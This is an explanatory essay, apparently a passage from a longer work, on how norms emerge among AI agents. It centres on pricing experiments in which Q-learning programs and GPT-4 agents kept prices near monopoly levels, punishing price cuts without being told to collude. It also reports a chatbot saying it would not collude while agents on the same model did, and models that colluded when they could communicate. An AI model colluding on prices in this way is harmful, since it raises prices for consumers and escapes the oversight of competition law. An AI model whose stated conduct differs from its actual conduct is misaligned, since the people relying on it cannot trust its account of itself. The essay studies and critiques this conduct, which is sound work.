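Ferrarotti and colleagues call their approach interactionist, after the debate in psychology about whether the person or the situation explains behaviour. They warn that agents that learn from one another can spread harmful habits as quickly as useful ones, and that investigators may struggle to find where an error began. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* adds the risks of herding among trading agents in an electricity grid and "implicit social scoring" in a welfare system. Most of these risks are so far hypothetical, and pricing is the case with the most evidence.

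### Rules fixed in advance and norms left to emerge

Engineers have two traditions for getting agents to coordinate. One is the social law, a set of restrictions that a designer places on every agent's actions before the system runs. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea in the 1990s, using traffic rules for robots on a grid as their main example. A good social law prevents collisions but still lets each robot reach its destination. The designer can prove in advance that no robots will crash if they all obey.

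The designer also has to foresee what the robots will encounter. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2020) points out that fixed norms can become irrelevant as the environment changes. Some systems therefore add rules while they run. A central program watches for conflicts and, when one occurs, prohibits, for example, the action an agent took just before it.

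In the other tradition, agents start without a rule and learn from their encounters which action to prefer, as in the letter game. This needs no central authority, but different groups of agents may adopt different norms, and nobody can look up which one is in force. Morris-Martin and colleagues also cite the view that letting norms emerge this way works poorly when many conflicts depend on one another.

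Researchers in this tradition usually say a norm has emerged once a set share of agents has adopted it, anywhere from 35 to 100 per cent. At 35 per cent, two incompatible norms can both have emerged in the same population. A high threshold avoids that problem, but copies of one model can reach even 100 per cent through their shared training alone. The definition also leaves out whether the pattern lasts and whether anyone objects when agents depart from it. Designers cannot use it to measure success, because a harmful practice can meet the threshold as easily as a useful one.

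Morris-Martin and colleagues propose a way to combine the traditions. An agent that finds a rule missing or unhelpful sends a request to a "synthesizer" agent, which knows more about the system. The synthesizers draft a rule and vote on it, and a final authority, the "Oracle", approves it. The rule then goes on an explicit list and counts as emerged when enough agents adopt it. They base this on Elinor Ostrom's finding that shared resources are better managed when the people affected by the rules help to make them. They did not test the proposal in an experiment, but LLM agents could at least write such requests in ordinary language.

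The choice between the traditions does not depend on what norms are. A designer may want an explicit list of norms because people can inspect and amend it, whether the designer thinks norms exist only in individual dispositions or are facts about groups.

### Pricing programs that learned to punish

Shops, airlines and petrol stations increasingly let software set their prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would keep prices high without being told to. Two programs sold similar products in a simulated market. In each period, each program simultaneously chose one of 15 prices, knowing only the two prices from the period before. They had no other way to communicate.

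The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with a value for every price in every situation. Two previous prices make 225 situations, so the table had 3,375 cells. After each period the program updated the cell it had just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation).

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much future profit counts compared with present profit. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest value. They needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle down.

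Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale where 0 per cent is the profit under ordinary competition and 100 per cent is the profit if a monopolist owned both firms. The programs reached between 70 and 90 per cent across different settings of the learning method, and 85 per cent in the main experiment. The figure fell to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

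To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to lower its price for a single period. The other then cut its own price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54. Both then raised their prices again, and most of these price wars ended after five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the first program lost more from the forced cut than it gained. After a small cut, both programs went even lower in the next period, which would be odd if they were just drifting back to their usual prices.

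A short calculation shows why the threat of a price war can keep prices up. In this market each firm earns about 0.223 per period at the competitive price and 0.338 at the monopoly price. A firm that undercuts a rival charging the monopoly price can earn about 0.412, but only until the rival reacts. If the rival then competes for ever, undercutting pays only when

0.412 + 0.223δ/(1 − δ) > 0.338/(1 − δ),

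that is, when δ is below about 0.39. The programs normally had a δ of 0.95. When the researchers lowered it to 0.35, the profit gain dropped to 16 per cent.

The high prices do well on Anagnou and Salge's tests. Programs without memory cannot punish a price cut, and when Calvano and colleagues removed the memory, prices fell almost to the competitive level. Identical programs also settled on different prices in different sessions, depending on their history together. This is better evidence of social maintenance than anyone has for the shared letter. Yet each program is a table of numbers, so it would be strange to say that it regards a price cut as wrong.

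### The same market with language models

Few firms would wait hundreds of thousands of periods for a program to learn. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for only 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, and kept notes for its next decision. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or the fact that the competitor was software.

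The researchers compared two prompt wordings, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. The second wording led to an average price of 1.69. The first led to higher prices and to profits close to those of a monopolist, who would charge 1.92. A shopkeeper could easily write either prompt without intending any harm.

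One possible reason is that some agents' notes contained plans to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues tested this by going back to earlier points in the runs and replacing an agent's notes with such a plan. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, and it fell by 0.038 when they inserted plans to undercut the competitor instead. These effects are small, but they show that the notes influenced the prices.

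There is less evidence that the agents punished one another. With the first wording, an agent lowered its price by about 0.10 for every 1.00 that its competitor had cut in the previous period. With the second, it lowered its price by only 0.02. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with reward and punishment, but the reaction is much weaker than the price wars between Q-learning programs. The estimate also comes from a regression on prices the agents chose themselves, whereas Calvano's team forced a price cut and observed the response.

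In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first wording. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. On Calvano's scale the average profit gain was about 43 per cent, so the newer model still priced well above the competitive level, though its profits were further from a monopolist's.

Economic theory suggests that impatience should help consumers, because an impatient seller gains more from undercutting. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) similarly predicts that high prices are harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other. But when Fish and colleagues told both GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profits, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, perhaps because the instruction did not make the agents impatient.

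In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which competition should be fiercer, because the products were identical and the cheaper seller got every customer. Theory predicts prices barely above cost in such a market, and most standard learning programs ended up there. LLM agents that saw the full price history and named one price per period kept prices high. Other LLM agents saw a summary and, every 25 periods, issued a set of probabilities from which a program drew the prices. Their prices moved towards the competitive level when they faced agents of the same kind.

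Mixed pairs behaved differently again, with one agent sometimes holding a high price while the other sold just below it, until the first briefly cut its price to win back customers. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors cannot rely on examining the prompt and the underlying model. The operator at the start of this section could therefore change the pattern by changing the model, what the agents see or whom they face.

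Evidence from real markets is consistent with this. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. The stations chose whether to adopt it, so the comparison is less reliable than an experiment. Still, an inspector who examined only one station's software would not have known whether to expect higher margins.

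### Why the law has trouble reaching the pattern

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and courts take this to require an agreement. Firms that keep prices high without an agreement, by watching one another, engage in tacit collusion, which the Supreme Court described in 1993 as "not in itself unlawful". In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing but stop short of an agreement. European courts still allow a firm to adapt intelligently to what its competitors do.

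A 2016 European case, *Eturas*, shows how far the wider term, "concerted practice", reaches. The operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent the agencies using it a message about a cap on discounts. The Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. Two pricing agents that see only each other's prices have no such message to accept or reject.

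Economists and lawyers mean different things by collusion. Calvano and colleagues follow economists in defining it as a scheme of rewards and punishments that keeps prices up, which resembles sanction-based accounts of norms. The law requires an agreement, which is closer to Gilbert's joint commitment. Learning programs can meet the economists' definition without anything like an agreement.

Lawmakers have a practical reason for requiring an agreement. A judge can order managers to stop meeting their competitors, but can hardly order a seller to ignore a price that everyone can see. Forbidding agents to answer one price cut with another is not enough either, because ordinary competitors do that too. Unlike ordinary competitors, Calvano's programs returned to the high price afterwards, and their temporary cut made undercutting unprofitable.

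Intention is just as hard to find. Fish and colleagues imagine a careful merchant who asks a chatbot whether it would collude. When they asked ChatGPT in 2024, it said it would not, although agents running on GPT-4 had kept prices high in their experiments. They quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His statement puts pressure on firms to understand their software, but it does not make a high price count as an agreement.

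Recent cases and statutes have mostly dealt with firms that share software or data. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, over its use of confidential data from competing landlords. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would stop the software from using competitors' confidential data when it sets rents, and let RealPage train it on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old. Also in 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Las Vegas hotels restrained trade simply by licensing the same pricing software.

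New York and California also passed laws in 2025. New York's is aimed at landlords who set rents with software that combines several owners' data. California's prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, so a plaintiff who relies on that rule still has to show a conspiracy. Neither law clearly covers two sellers whose separate agents learn from public prices.

The legal position could change if agents can write to each other. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models had other means of communication and used them to collude. In such cases, prosecutors would have messages to show a court, but they would still have to persuade it that an exchange between two programs amounts to an agreement between the firms that own them.

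### Who answers for a norm nobody chose?

One candidate is the group itself. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some organised groups, such as companies and courts, are agents in their own right. In this account, an agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on these representations. List thinks a company qualifies because social scientists cannot explain its behaviour well without attributing goals to it.

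Most groups are not group agents. List excludes the pedestrians on a street, and even villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. Two pricing agents don't seem to form a group agent either, because the way each one chooses prices explains the result without any goal that belongs to the pair. A norm can therefore be a fact about a group even though there is no group agent to blame for it. A team of agents with a common plan and a procedure for revising it would be a better candidate for group agency.

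List is concerned about responsibility gaps. Following Johannes Himmelreich, he defines these as cases where an entity that is only minimally an agent does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a human who did the same would have been fully responsible. High prices without an agreement do not quite fit this definition legally, because two human managers who behaved the same way would not be liable either. This gap in competition law existed before the software, but algorithms may widen it, since early experiments rarely found tacit collusion among three human sellers and almost never among four, though some later ones did.

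People can still be responsible for their part. List names three roles that carry responsibility for an AI system: operating it knowingly, authorising its use, and designing it. In pricing, these roles fall to different parties with different knowledge. A developer knows the model but not the market it will enter. A seller decides what the agent sees and how often it sets a price, which made a large difference in Bichler's experiments, but does not control the competitor's agent. An online marketplace can observe all the sellers and change the rules they compete under. When nobody intended the outcome, the marketplace may be best placed to notice and correct it, even though it set none of the prices.

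List also thinks that AI systems could one day be responsible themselves, if they can make moral judgements, have the relevant information and control their choices. He proposes that, until then, regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if a legal representative takes full responsibility for them. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, whom he cites as opponents, argue that even a robot with all the right capacities would not be responsible, because of how its makers gave it its values. In reply to a similar worry, List says that parents shape their children but are not responsible for what those children do as adults. The comparison is weak for current agents, because their makers can retrain them or switch them off, which parents cannot do to an adult child.

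Strict liability would avoid the dispute by making owners pay for harm even when they were not at fault. It works best when the harm is obvious, as in a car crash. When the harm is a high price, a court would need to know what the competitive price would have been. Researchers can calculate that in a simulated market, but in a real one the parties would argue about it. The court would also have to divide the damages between the sellers whose agents jointly produced the high price.

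A referee whom List quotes suggests vicarious liability, under which a firm is liable for an agent that acts unreasonably on its behalf, much as an employer is liable for an employee. This requires no view about the agent's mind, but it does require a standard of reasonable pricing. The law does not yet treat responding to a competitor's public price as unreasonable.

### Decisions that can be taken now

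A firm can test its pricing agent against several likely competitors before using it, however the firm defines a norm. It can repeat Calvano's intervention by forcing one agent to cut its price and recording whether the other punishes the cut and then returns to the high price. A marketplace can run the same test on its sellers' agents. Investigators would also need a record of what every agent saw and did. List recommends a kind of flight recorder for each AI system, but one seller's recorder would cover only that seller's side of a price war.

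Legislators can restrict the sharing of confidential data, or require each firm to name a person responsible for its agents, without deciding whether software can agree to anything. They could also drop the requirement of an agreement and regulate what agents do instead, but they would then have to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition.

Other decisions depend more on the philosophy. Holding an agent itself responsible makes sense only if it can recognise a reason as a reason. Searle would deny that an agent can do this, while List thinks it is possible in principle. A court could face the same dispute if one seller's agent writes "Let's both stay at 1.90" and the other replies "Agreed", because the judge might have to decide whether either agent was ready to commit itself. A legislature could remove that question by binding firms to what their agents write.
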